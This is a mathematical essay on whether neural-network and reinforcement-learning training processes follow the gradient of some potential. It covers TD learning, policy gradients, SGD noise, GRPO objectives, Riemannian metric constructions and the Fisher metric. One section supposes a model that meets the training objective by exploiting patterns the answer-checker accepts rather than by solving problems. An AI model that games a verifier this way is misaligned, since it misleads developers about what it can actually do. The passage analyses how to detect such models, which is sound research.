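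For $v$ to be a gradient, the matrix of these derivatives, its Jacobian, must be symmetric. If the Jacobian is asymmetric at even one point, $v$ is not the gradient of any function in any neighbourhood of that point. Conversely, when $v$ is defined on all of flat space and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, $v$ is the gradient of some function. This test assumes the ordinary flat metric, and it is considerably weaker if the metric can be chosen freely.

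The spiral in the round bowl, with velocity $(-x-y,\; x-y)$, fails the symmetry test because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are −1 and 1. Its height still decreases all the way down, so a flow that fails the test can still lower the objective, though not by steepest descent.

A field that fails the test can also imply contradictory preferences. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to extract a reward from the field a robot uses to choose its actions. They note that if the field has no potential, the extracted reward can rank action A above B, B above C, and C above A. They therefore train a network that outputs a single number and use its gradient as the field, which guarantees that the field passes the test.

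### Two players without a common objective

Consider a game in which one player chooses $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to lower it. Each follows the gradient of its own objective:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x$$

The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are 1 and −1, so the pair has no common potential. The players circle the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ forever, as in the earlier example with velocity $(-y, x)$ but in the opposite direction. With finite steps they spiral outward, because each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps.

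Two networks trained against each other can each have a differentiable objective when the other is held fixed, even though no single function describes both objectives. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

Whether such a system settles depends on how much of its motion is rotation. Schaul and colleagues added rotation to their tests by turning each gradient through a fixed angle. Turning the downhill direction of the round bowl by 45 degrees gives the inward spiral, apart from its speed, and turning it by 90 degrees gives the players' circular motion. For any linear field, the Jacobian splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and only the symmetric part changes the distance to the rest point. In the $xy$ game, the symmetric part is zero, so that distance stays constant.

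### Temporal-difference learning

The same split explains why temporal-difference learning works. The method estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward expected from that state onward, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. After a move from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the method shifts its estimate $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.

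This resembles gradient descent on the squared gap between the two. But the gap depends on both estimates, so a true gradient step would change $V(s')$ as well, and the algorithm leaves it alone. Take three states that follow one another in a cycle. On average, and up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{dV_1}{dt} = r_1 + \gamma V_2 - V_1$$

and similarly for $V_2$ and $V_3$, whose successors are states 3 and 1. Here $V_2$ affects the velocity of $V_1$, but $V_1$ has no effect on the velocity of $V_2$. One off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian is $\gamma$ and its mirror image is 0, so the update is the gradient of nothing.

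It converges all the same. Let $e_i$ be the error in $V_i$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\left(e_1^2+e_2^2+e_3^2\right) = -\left(e_1^2+e_2^2+e_3^2\right) + \gamma\left(e_1e_2+e_2e_3+e_3e_1\right)$$

The sum of the products never exceeds the sum of the squares, and $\gamma$ is below 1, so the estimates spiral in and the total error falls to zero.

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, proved a general version. They considered value estimates that are linear in some chosen features, with states visited at their long-run frequencies. The expected update then has the same symmetric part as half the downhill gradient of

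$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[e(s)^2\right] + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(e(s')-e(s)\right)^2\right]$$

where $e$ is the difference from the algorithm's own resting point. The function penalises errors, and also errors that change from one state to the next. Since the two updates make equal progress towards the solution, convergence proofs for gradient descent carry over almost word for word. The argument needs linearity, though, and as Liu and Olshevsky note, temporal-difference learning with a nonlinear estimator can diverge. Neural networks are nonlinear estimators, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

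### A policy gradient that is no gradient

Other reinforcement-learning methods directly adjust the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual justification is that they follow the gradient of the expected discounted reward. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) showed that the commonly used update need not follow the gradient of any function. An October 2026 revision kept the main result and tightened the statements around it.

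The correct gradient multiplies the contribution from step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Most implementations leave this outer factor out, although they still discount future rewards when estimating how good an action is. In the counterexample, an agent starts in state 1 and either continues to state 2, with probability $\sigma(\theta_1)$, or stops. In state 2 it earns a reward of 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta_2)$, and the episode ends. Here $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which turns any number into a probability. The discounted objective is $\gamma\,\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2)$, and the two candidate updates are

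$$\text{true gradient: } \big(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2),\;\; \gamma\,\sigma(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)\big)$$

$$\text{usual update: } \big(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2),\;\; \sigma(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)\big)$$

The usual update lacks a factor of $\gamma$ in its second component, because the reward is immediate from state 2 and the implementation ignores the delay in reaching that state. Its cross derivatives are $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, so the update fails the symmetry test at every point.

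The failure is harmless in this example because, for any positive $\gamma$, both components of the update still increase the overall chance of success, $\sigma(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2)$. The update is also steepest ascent on that chance under a metric that assigns greater length to movement along $\theta_1$.

The paper's other example is more worrying. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 in every state, and $\gamma$ is 0. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 loses 1. In the second, action 1 loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Action 1 is clearly better. But with $\gamma=0$ the update uses only immediate rewards, so the first state contributes $2p(1-p)$ and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The sum is always negative, so training drives $p$ to zero, which is the worst possible policy under both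 the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

The symmetry test cannot detect this failure because, with one parameter, every smooth velocity is the derivative of some potential. Here the potential is $-2p$, the reverse of what anyone would want. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

They also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library and found that all eight omit the outer factor. Only one of the original papers acknowledges this, and two give an incorrect gradient. The revised version notes that the complete algorithms also reuse old data, rescale the gradient or add other terms, so the theorem about the plain update does not automatically apply to them. They write that it is an open question why methods without the outer factor work well in practice.

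### Minibatch noise and the long run

Ordinary supervised training passes the symmetry test on average, because the minibatch gradient, averaged over all possible minibatches, is the gradient of the full loss. But noise that averages to zero can still change which parameter values training visits most often.

Suppose the loss is the round bowl $(x^2+y^2)/2$, and the noise has four times as much variance along $x$ as along $y$. In the standard continuous approximation, the long-run density of the parameters is proportional to $e^{-\Phi/T}$, where the temperature $T$ sets the overall strength of the noise and

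$$\Phi = \frac{x^2}{8} + \frac{y^2}{2}$$

The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have losses of 2 and 0.5, yet training visits them equally often, because $\Phi$ is 0.5 at both.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, made this argument for deep networks. They define the temperature as the learning rate divided by twice the batch size. Assuming a unique long-run distribution exists, they proved that the effective potential $\Phi$ matches the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. They then measured the noise in small image classifiers and found it concentrated in 0.3% to 2% of the available directions.

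Uneven noise can also make the parameters circulate, as the symmetry test shows. Let $D$ be the noise covariance, $H$ the Hessian of a quadratic loss, and $x$ the displacement from the minimum. Circulation is absent only if $D^{-1}Hx$ is a gradient. This requires $D^{-1}H$ to be symmetric, which happens only when the noise and the curvature share the same axes. If the noise is stretched at an angle to the curvature's axes, the parameters tend to drift in closed loops around the minimum instead of jittering at random.

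Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops by training a small network on 7-by-7-pixel digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights showed slow periodic components and stayed correlated over very long lags. This is some evidence of loops, but slow drift along a nearly flat direction would also produce long correlations. Chaudhari and Soatto also acknowledge that practical training lasts only a few passes, so it may stop long before any long-run distribution applies.

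Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues questioned the continuous approximation itself in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024). When the learning rate is small, the approximation tracks real training over a fixed period. But the time it needs to settle grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks, so its long-run distribution may be a poor guide to the real algorithm. They analyzed the discrete steps directly and proved that training spends exponentially more time near critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero, than elsewhere. Training concentrates around the minimum of an energy that depends on both the loss and the noise. That minimum need not be the global minimum of the loss.

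This is in tension with Chaudhari and Soatto's claim that the most likely locations are not critical points of the loss. The results differ partly because they apply to different learning rates. The displacement Chaudhari and Soatto predict grows with the learning rate and disappears as it goes to zero. Azizian and colleagues also assume some noise in every direction, which is hard to reconcile with noise confined to about 1% of directions. In both analyses, the loss alone doesn't determine where training ends up.

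Later summaries mostly agree with the earlier account. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that uneven noise can produce circular currents around critical points. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) adds that the noise changes with the parameters and often has heavy tails, which allow sudden long jumps. A matrix's eigenvectors can rotate while its eigenvalues stay the same, so the nearly constant eigenvalues that Chaudhari and Soatto observed during training don't establish their conclusion that the noise is nearly constant.

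### What reinforcement learning of language models climbs

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes the right ones more likely. If the whole answer counts as one action, there are no later steps, so an implementation has no discount to drop and Nota and Thomas's objection does not apply.

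Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the common updates climb in this setting. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Each method multiplies the update from an answer by a weight, which depends on whether that answer was right and how many of the others were. Averaged over all the answers the model might have written, the update for one question is

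$$\kappa(p)\,\nabla p$$

for some function $\kappa$. Any such field is a gradient, because we can choose $h$ with $h' = \kappa$, and then $\nabla h(p) = \kappa(p)\nabla p$. Averaging $h(p)$ over the questions gives a single objective for the whole run. The methods differ only in $h$:

| Method | How it weights answers | $h(p)$ with large groups | $\kappa$ at $p=0.01$ | $\kappa$ at $p=0.5$ | $\kappa$ at $p=0.99$ |
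|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | Averages over the right answers only | about $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | Reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation | about $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) therefore amplifies the update from questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The approximation depends on the group size. With only two answers per question, GRPO's objective is proportional to $p$ itself under Davis and Recht's formula. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a single question, where GRPO's expected update is the ideal gradient times a factor that depends on the success probability.

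Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain $p$. If a model can learn to answer every training question with certainty, all of them have the same maximum. The choice of $h$ affects the path training takes and, when the model cannot learn to answer every question with certainty, which questions it improves on.

Their result assumes fresh answers from the current model, but developers usually generate a large batch of answers and take several steps on it, so all but the first step use answers from an older version of the model. GRPO compensates by multiplying each token's term by the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO also clips this ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) explains that a token in a better-than-average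 answer stops contributing once its ratio exceeds an upper limit, and a token in a worse-than-average answer stops once its ratio drops below a lower limit. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token in a better-than-average answer that started with probability 0.5 contributes nothing after its probability passes 0.6.

The first step on a batch still follows the intended direction. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) shows that, at the parameters that produced the answers, the gradient of GRPO's formula is exactly the policy gradient normalised by the standard deviation. Later steps follow the gradient of a formula built from old answers, and the formula changes with the next batch. Each batch therefore has its own potential, but there may be no single potential for the whole run. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes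 two further distortions in PPO, the method from which GRPO takes its clipping. Clipping biases the direction of the update, and a ratio for one action does not correct the probability of the whole sequence.

These distortions can be useful. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters trained on school mathematics problems, taking 32 steps on each batch. The two schemes that clipped the ratio scored between 52.1% and 53.8%, compared with 52.6% for training on fresh answers. The two schemes without clipping scored between 46.3% and 49.1%. Each scheme ran with only two random seeds, but the gap between the clipped and unclipped schemes is much larger than the difference between seeds.

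Clipping hinders early learning when the data is much older. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at a staleness setting of 1,024. The standard limits stopped a growing share of tokens from contributing to the update, and widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning. The remaining danger came from a particular class of updates on poor answers that the current model had drifted away from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drops some updates of this kind by masking poorly scored answers when the current model has diverged too far from the one that wrote them. Accuracy scores show that such corrections help, but not whether the corrected update has a potential.

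### When the reward depends on the other answers

Some newer rewards pay an answer for being different from others in its group, to stop the model from repeating itself. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that this changes what GRPO climbs. The gradient of the group's average reward would count an answer's own reward plus its full effect on the rewards of the others. In a group of $K$ answers, GRPO's expected update counts that effect with weight $-1/(K-1)$. Subtracting the group's mean therefore turns the answers into rivals in a zero-sum game. (Gao and colleagues analyse the version without division by the standard deviation.)

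If two answers are equally good, they receive the same reward whether they are identical or completely different, and subtracting the mean leaves zero for each. GRPO therefore gives no credit for diversity when there are only two answers. For a simple bonus that rewards differing answers, the update still has an explicit potential, but the bonus has a third of its proper weight with four answers and three-sevenths with eight.

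If the bonus multiplies quality by difference, a good answer gains more from the comparison than the poor answer it is compared with. The expected update then has a rotating part, as in the $xy$ game. Gao and colleagues show that with more than two answers per group, the expected update is not the gradient of any function.

The first test of the theory used a 9-billion-parameter model that answered four-option questions with a single letter, so its exact probabilities could be read. In all 12 runs with a closed-form prediction, the final probabilities differed from it by at most 0.018, summed over the four options. In a second experiment, the model had to match the spread of human answers in opinion surveys. GRPO with two answers per question collapsed the model onto the majority view and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, as the theory had predicted. An estimator that follows the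 true gradient lowered the error to 0.08. A potential that yields such predictions before the experiment explains the outcome. Those runs used fresh answers. In simulations with clipping and up to eight passes per batch, training still ended within 0.074 of the same predictions.

### How much a local or average potential recovers

A defender of gradient-flow models can reply that some quantity still decreases in most of these cases. For the inward spiral it is the height, and for linear temporal-difference learning it is the error. The players who circle without moving inward would also spiral in if each player's objective included a small penalty for distance from zero. Averaging makes the models fit more cases, and the central flow is itself an average over oscillations.

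When training is noisy, a version of the reply applies to the probability distribution over the parameters training might have reached, rather than to one set of parameters. Chaudhari and Soatto proved that, in their approximation, a measure of the distance between this distribution and its long-run form always falls. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the distribution follows a gradient flow in the space of probability distributions.

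Approximate updates can also point uphill without being gradients. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses a method that estimates gradients by trying low-compute random changes to a network's weight matrices. In its example with two parameter directions, the simplest random changes and unit noise, the true gradient is proportional to $(1, 2)$ and the expected update to $(0.5, 0.4)$. This expected update is not the gradient of any function, but small steps along it still increase the smooth objective.

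The reply is therefore often right about descent, but it is weaker on steepest descent, because Nota and Thomas's update is not an ordinary gradient on any region, however small. Local potentials may also fail to fit together. For example, in the $xy$ game the coordinate $y$ falls steadily near $(1,0)$ but is rising half a turn later. The average position over a full turn is the centre of the circle, which never moves, so a potential for the average motion leaves out the circling. For noisy training, the formula for the falling distance contains the long-run distribution, which takes far too much computation to find for a large network. The potentials of Davis and Recht and of Gao and colleagues are more useful because their formulas use only the rewards, the group size and the model's probabilities.

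### The training loss and the network's own goal

The potential is a function of the parameters and describes how training changes them. Even if all four assumptions hold and we know the potential exactly, it doesn't follow that the trained network computes this function or acts to reduce it. For example, gradient descent on a linear network lowers the squared error, but the trained network only multiplies its input by a matrix and has no goal in any useful sense.

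Some networks may choose their outputs in pursuit of a goal, but the training loss doesn't determine which goal. Every objective in Davis and Recht's family reaches its maximum when the model puts all its probability on correct answers to the training questions. Suppose two models do this. One works out each answer, while the other relies on patterns in what the checking program accepts, which happen to match correctness on every training question. Both models have the same potential and zero gradient, so the flow would change neither. On a new question where the patterns don't match correctness, the two could answer differently.

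The starting point and the path determine which of the two networks training reaches. A good enough model of the path might predict the final parameters, but researchers would still have to work out what a network with those parameters computes. To tell the two networks apart, they would need to test them on questions where the correct answer differs from the one the checker tends to accept, or examine the computation inside each network.

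## Can almost any process be written as a Riemannian gradient flow?

The symmetry test measures steepness with the flat metric, but an update that fails the test is nearly always steepest descent under some other metric. Allowing other metrics weakens the gradient-flow claim more than it rescues it, because we learn little about a process from a description that fits almost every process.

### Building a metric to fit

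Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, considered a continuous flow and a differentiable function $J$ that decreases along every path except at rest points. They proved that some Riemannian metric makes the flow the gradient flow of $J$ wherever the velocity is not zero.

The metric comes from an explicit recipe, which Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, sets out step by step. Let $v$ be the velocity at some point, and let $q = -\nabla J^\top v$ be the rate at which $J$ falls there, which is positive by assumption. Split any small displacement $u$ into a multiple of the velocity and a remainder $u_0$ that leaves $J$ level:

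$$u = k\,v + u_0, \qquad k = -\frac{\nabla J^\top u}{q}$$

Now define the squared length of $u$ as

$$u^\top G\,u = q\,k^2 + \|u_0\|^2$$

Under this definition, the velocity is perpendicular to every displacement that keeps $J$ level, so any sideways movement adds length without lowering $J$. To check that the speed is right too, take the inner product of $v$ with any $u$. The multiple for $v$ itself is 1 and its remainder is zero, so

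$$v^\top G\,u = q\,k = -\nabla J^\top u$$

This holds for every $u$, so $Gv = -\nabla J$, which is the equation of a Riemannian gradient flow.

The recipe uses only one fact about the flow, that $q$ is positive. We measured $u_0$ with its ordinary length, but any other metric would also work, and Bárta notes that different choices generally give different results.

### The spiral as steepest descent

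Take the spiral from the round bowl and let it turn at any rate $w$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - wy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = wx - y$$

It fails the flat symmetry test unless $w = 0$. But $J = (x^2+y^2)/2$ falls at the rate $x^2+y^2$ for every $w$, so the theorem applies everywhere except at the centre.

Describe a small displacement by its outward part $\rho$ and its anticlockwise part $\tau$. The recipe gives

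$$\text{squared length} = \rho^2 + (\tau + w\rho)^2$$

Only $\rho$ changes $J$. For a given step inward, the shortest displacement under this metric makes the second bracket zero, so the state moves $w$ units anticlockwise for every unit inward, which is exactly the spiral. With $w=100$, the state circles the centre about 16 times while its distance from the centre shrinks by a factor of 2.7, and this path is steepest descent under the metric.

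The metric breaks down at the centre. With $w=1$, its matrix in the coordinates $x$ and $y$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \text{ on the } x\text{-axis}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix} \text{ on the } y\text{-axis}$$

These matrices stay the same as we approach the centre. No single matrix can equal both, so the metric has no continuous extension to the centre.

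### Cycles and spirals

Some motions are not gradient flows under any smooth metric. The simplest example is a closed cycle. The potential must keep falling along a gradient flow, which is impossible if the motion returns to its starting point. So no metric makes the players' circling in the $xy$ game a gradient flow on a fixed potential.

A spiral into a rest point also fails, although this takes a short calculation. Let $H$ be the Hessian of $J$ at the rest point, $G$ the metric there, and $A$ the matrix of the linearized flow, so that a small displacement $z$ changes at the rate $Az$. The gradient of $J$ is zero at the rest point, so differentiating the equation of motion leaves only

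$$A = -G^{-1}H$$

A positive-definite matrix has a square root, so we can rewrite this as

$$G^{1/2}A\,G^{-1/2} = -G^{-1/2}H\,G^{-1/2}$$

The right-hand side is symmetric and therefore has real eigenvalues. The left-hand side has the same eigenvalues as $A$, so those are real too. Rotation requires complex eigenvalues, and the spiral has $-1 \pm iw$. (If $A$ has a zero eigenvalue, the linearized flow can miss a rotation in the real one, so the test is only reliable at a non-degenerate rest point, where there is none.)

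This is a standard fact for the flat metric, and *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) lists it among the properties of gradient systems. Bárta proved the version in which the metric can be chosen freely, and showed that no twice-differentiable potential $J$ makes a spiral of this kind a gradient flow near its centre.

These tests separate cases that the flat symmetry test lumps together:

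| Process | Does a fixed quantity always fall? | Eigenvalues at the rest point | Gradient flow under some smooth metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $xy$ game | No | $\pm i$ | No |
| Spiral in the bowl | Yes | $-1 \pm iw$ | Only away from the centre |
| Temporal-difference learning, three states in a cycle, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Yes | $-0.1$ and $-1.45 \pm 0.78i$ | Only away from the solution |
| Policy update without the outer discount, two-state example | Yes | No rest point | Yes |

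Rescaling one parameter is enough to write the policy update as a Riemannian gradient flow. Temporal-difference learning lowers its error all the way to the solution, but no smooth metric defined on a region that includes the solution makes it steepest descent.

Gradient descent with momentum also can't always be written as a Riemannian gradient flow. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $k$, it behaves roughly like a weight on a spring with friction $\beta$, and its state consists of a position and a velocity. The eigenvalues of this system are complex when $\beta^2 < 4k$, so with light friction the state spirals into the minimum.

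If a theory specifies the potential $J$, the process must meet stricter conditions. Bílý (2014), in *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points*, studied when the metric extends continuously to an isolated rest point, and Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, found the exact conditions for a smooth extension. They assume an invertible Hessian and some regularity at the rest points. If $J$ has a single minimum and no other rest points, $J$ must decrease wherever the state moves, the flow must come to rest at the minimum, and the matrix $HA$ must be symmetric with negative eigenvalues, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$ and $A$ is the Jacobian of the flow's vector field, both at the minimum.

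Brooks and Maas use Markov chains to illustrate how a quantity can always fall without the process following its steepest descent. These chains jump at random between finitely many states at fixed rates. The probabilities of the states approach a long-run distribution, and the relative entropy, which measures how far they are from that distribution, always falls. But the flow is a gradient flow of relative entropy only under detailed balance, when long-run jumps from A to B are as frequent as jumps from B to A. A ring of three states with jumps in only one direction violates detailed balance. Its probabilities spiral towards one third each, with eigenvalues of about $-1.5 \pm 0.87i$ if the jumps occur at rate 1.

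### Finding something that falls

The theorem needs a falling quantity. A wide class of flows has one, called a complete Lyapunov function, which falls along every path outside the chain-recurrent set (the states to which a path can return if we allow it arbitrarily small jumps along the way). Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, proved that in any closed and bounded region outside this set, we can choose the rate of descent first and then find a complete Lyapunov function that falls at that rate, which can serve as the potential.

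Adding time to the state as an extra coordinate makes it easier still. The state becomes $(x,t)$ and its velocity $(dx/dt, 1)$, which is never zero. The function $J = -t$ falls at rate 1 along every path. The theorem therefore supplies a metric everywhere, and even the players' motion in the $xy$ game becomes a gradient flow. In a language model's text, the number of tokens can serve as time. Its negative falls at every step, so any text has some quantity that falls at each step.

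The motion also doesn't determine the potential. The flow with velocity $(-x, -2y)$ is the gradient flow of $(x^2 + 2y^2)/2$ under the Euclidean metric and of $(x^2+y^2)/2$ under the metric $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1/2)$, so we couldn't identify which function the system "really" minimises even from a perfect record of its motion.

### The dispute over learning rules

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, applied the same construction to learning. They call a learning rule effective if the loss is lower after some fixed time $m$, even if it rises in between. They proved that every effective rule in continuous time is natural gradient descent, meaning steepest descent under some metric, and they found the form that all such metrics must take. Their proof for finite steps requires a sufficiently small learning rate. They conjecture that the result holds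 for any sequence of updates that lowers a loss overall.

One of their examples is feedback alignment, which some neuroscientists consider more plausible for a brain than ordinary training. Ordinary training computes gradients by sending errors backwards through the network's own weights, whereas feedback alignment sends them through fixed random weights. Shoji and colleagues trained a linear network this way to classify handwritten digits and calculated the metric that converts the true gradient into the update. This illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it, because the metric has to exist whenever the loss falls and the steps are small.

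When the loss rises temporarily, Shoji and colleagues instead use its average over the next $m$ units of time as the potential, which does fall continuously. But calculating this potential at a given point requires running the rule forward from there, so it cannot help to predict the run.

The metric has the same problem, since its formula contains the update. Shoji and colleagues do not claim a new learning rule, but they conclude that their result supports the idea that "the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes". The proof gives this idea little support, because if a metric exists whenever the loss falls, calling a rule natural gradient descent adds no information beyond the fact that it lowers the loss.

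A more useful result in the same work is a measure of how much the metric has to distort the space. If $\psi$ is the angle between the update and the downhill gradient, the ratio of the metric's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is at least

$$\frac{1+|\sin\psi|}{1-|\sin\psi|}$$

For the spiral with $w=1$, the angle is 45 degrees and the ratio is at least 5.8. With $w=100$, the ratio is at least about 40,000. Finding that a process needs only a ratio near 1 is informative, because it means the process is close to ordinary gradient descent. But angles and eigenvalues depend on the coordinates, so the measure reintroduces the flat metric as a standard of comparison.

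In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020) had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same flexibility. Neuroscientists often propose that the brain lowers some objective function by gradient descent, and take the gradient to be the list of partial derivatives. This implicitly assumes a flat metric in whatever coordinates they happen to use.

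Surace and colleagues give an example with the cost $(x-1)^2$, starting from $x=2$. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent on $x$ reaches $x=1.61$ after 0.25 units of time, while gradient descent on $\sqrt{x}$ reaches $x=1.07$ in the same time. In one dimension, the choice of variable changes only the timing, but in two or more dimensions it also changes the route.

In 2007 a neuroscience researcher used a cost function and a flat metric to derive a rule for how a neuron adjusts its excitability. In 2013 others used the same cost function with a different metric and predicted different paths. In another case, measurements of synapses fitted a flat metric in suitably scaled coordinates, but Surace and colleagues doubted that the data could rule out a metric based on the energy the cell uses for each change.

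A metric on $n$ variables has $n(n+1)/2$ functions, and knowing the potential and the velocity everywhere fixes only $n$ combinations of them. If a hidden state has 4,000 numbers, nearly 8 million functions remain free. Surace and colleagues therefore ask theorists to state the metric as part of the theory and justify it from some principle, such as energy use, before fitting it to the motion.

The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about the value of a gradient-flow description when the metric can be chosen freely. Surace and colleagues have the better argument on that point.

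### The Fisher information metric

One metric that researchers can fix in advance comes from statistics. The Fisher information metric measures a change in parameters by how much it changes the probabilities a model gives to its outputs. For a model that gives output $y$ the probability $p(y\,|\,x,\theta)$, its entries are

$$F_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial\theta_j}\right]$$

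with the average taken over inputs and over the model's own outputs. Steepest descent under this metric is the usual meaning of "natural gradient", a narrower one than Shoji and colleagues use. As Sohl-Dickstein (2012), in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening*, explains, its purpose is to remove the effects of how someone happened to parameterize the function. Surace and colleagues add that, by a theorem of Chentsov, it is the only metric (up to scale) that behaves consistently when we summarise data without losing information about the parameters.

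For neural networks, though, $F$ is often not a metric at all. Take $f(x) = abx$, the two-weight network behind each pattern in the analysis by Saxe and colleagues. Treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and let the inputs have a mean square of 1. Then

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det F = a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0$$

The displacement $(a,-b)$ has length zero because it leaves the product $ab$ unchanged to first order. Raising $a$ by 1% and lowering $b$ by 1%, for example, changes $ab$ by only 0.01%, so the outputs hardly move. A Riemannian metric must give every nonzero displacement a positive length. $F$ also has no inverse, so the equation of motion is undefined. The same problem occurs in any network whose parameters can change continuously without changing the function it computes.

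We can get around this by tracking the product $u = ab$ instead of the two weights. The Fisher metric on $u$ is simply 1, and for a pattern of strength $s$ it gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = s - u$$

This is the equation of a single-layer network, which learns strong and weak patterns together. Ordinary gradient descent on the two weights instead gives $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$, and the network learns the patterns in stages. The Fisher metric therefore gives the wrong prediction for ordinary training of this network. But its predictions can be tested, which is an advantage over a metric built to fit the process.

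The right metric on $u$ is $1/(a^2+b^2)$, which equals $1/\sqrt{d^2+4u^2}$, where $d = a^2-b^2$. Because $d$ stays constant during training, the metric can be written down beforehand from the network's structure and starting weights. It is a small instance of the metrics Achour and colleagues derived for linear convolutional networks.

### A theory of cognition with both parts free

Ale's theory of cognition (December 2025, revised June 2026) specifies very little in advance, because Ale defines the components of the potential separately for each application. For a model that predicts video, the potential is a prediction error. For a classifier, it is the classification loss and the "cognitive state" is the network's parameters, so the equation describes training instead of the agent's internal computation.

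A second neural network produces the metric, and training adjusts that network to improve the agent's performance on the task. This is a sensible way to design a component, but the resulting metric isn't an estimate of the geometry of anyone's cognition.

Even so, the equation does rule out some behavior. Ale's potential depends only on the state, so a mind that obeyed the equation could not have a lasting internal rhythm or spiral smoothly into a resting state. The equation also could not describe hidden states that cycle, as those of some recurrent language models do. This is an awkward restriction for a universal rule, because breathing and walking both depend on rhythmic activity in the nervous system.

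Ale's own agents don't satisfy the restriction. After each step of the flow, the agent takes an action, and a separate encoder network then changes the internal state in response to the new observation. The potential need not fall during this change. The motion as a whole alternates between descent and correction, and the encoder may do much of the computation.

The maze experiments used a MiniGrid environment in which the agent sees only part of a grid, rarely earns rewards, and faces periodic switches of goal or task. Ale compared the geometric agent with a convolutional network and a recurrent one, all trained with PPO. The geometric agent lost less return at each switch, and its returns fluctuated less within a run. The other two earned slightly more, got back to 90% of their earlier return sooner, and recovered more often. Their returns also varied less across random seeds.

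Ale interprets this as a trade-off between robustness and plasticity. The result may also come from how Ale measures the shock at a switch, which is the average return before the switch minus the average return after it. An agent with a lower return before the switch has less to lose. Dividing the shock by the earlier return would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Ale also reports that the geometric agent's metric stayed stable across switches, while the same measure changed abruptly for the other agents. But the other agents have no learned metric, so their numbers must come from some other matrix.

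A second set of experiments used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with five random seeds per condition and part of the robot's observations hidden during training. The geometric agents did better here. They handled changes in gravity and joint damping about as well as a recurrent network, and better than a feedforward one when much of the input was missing.

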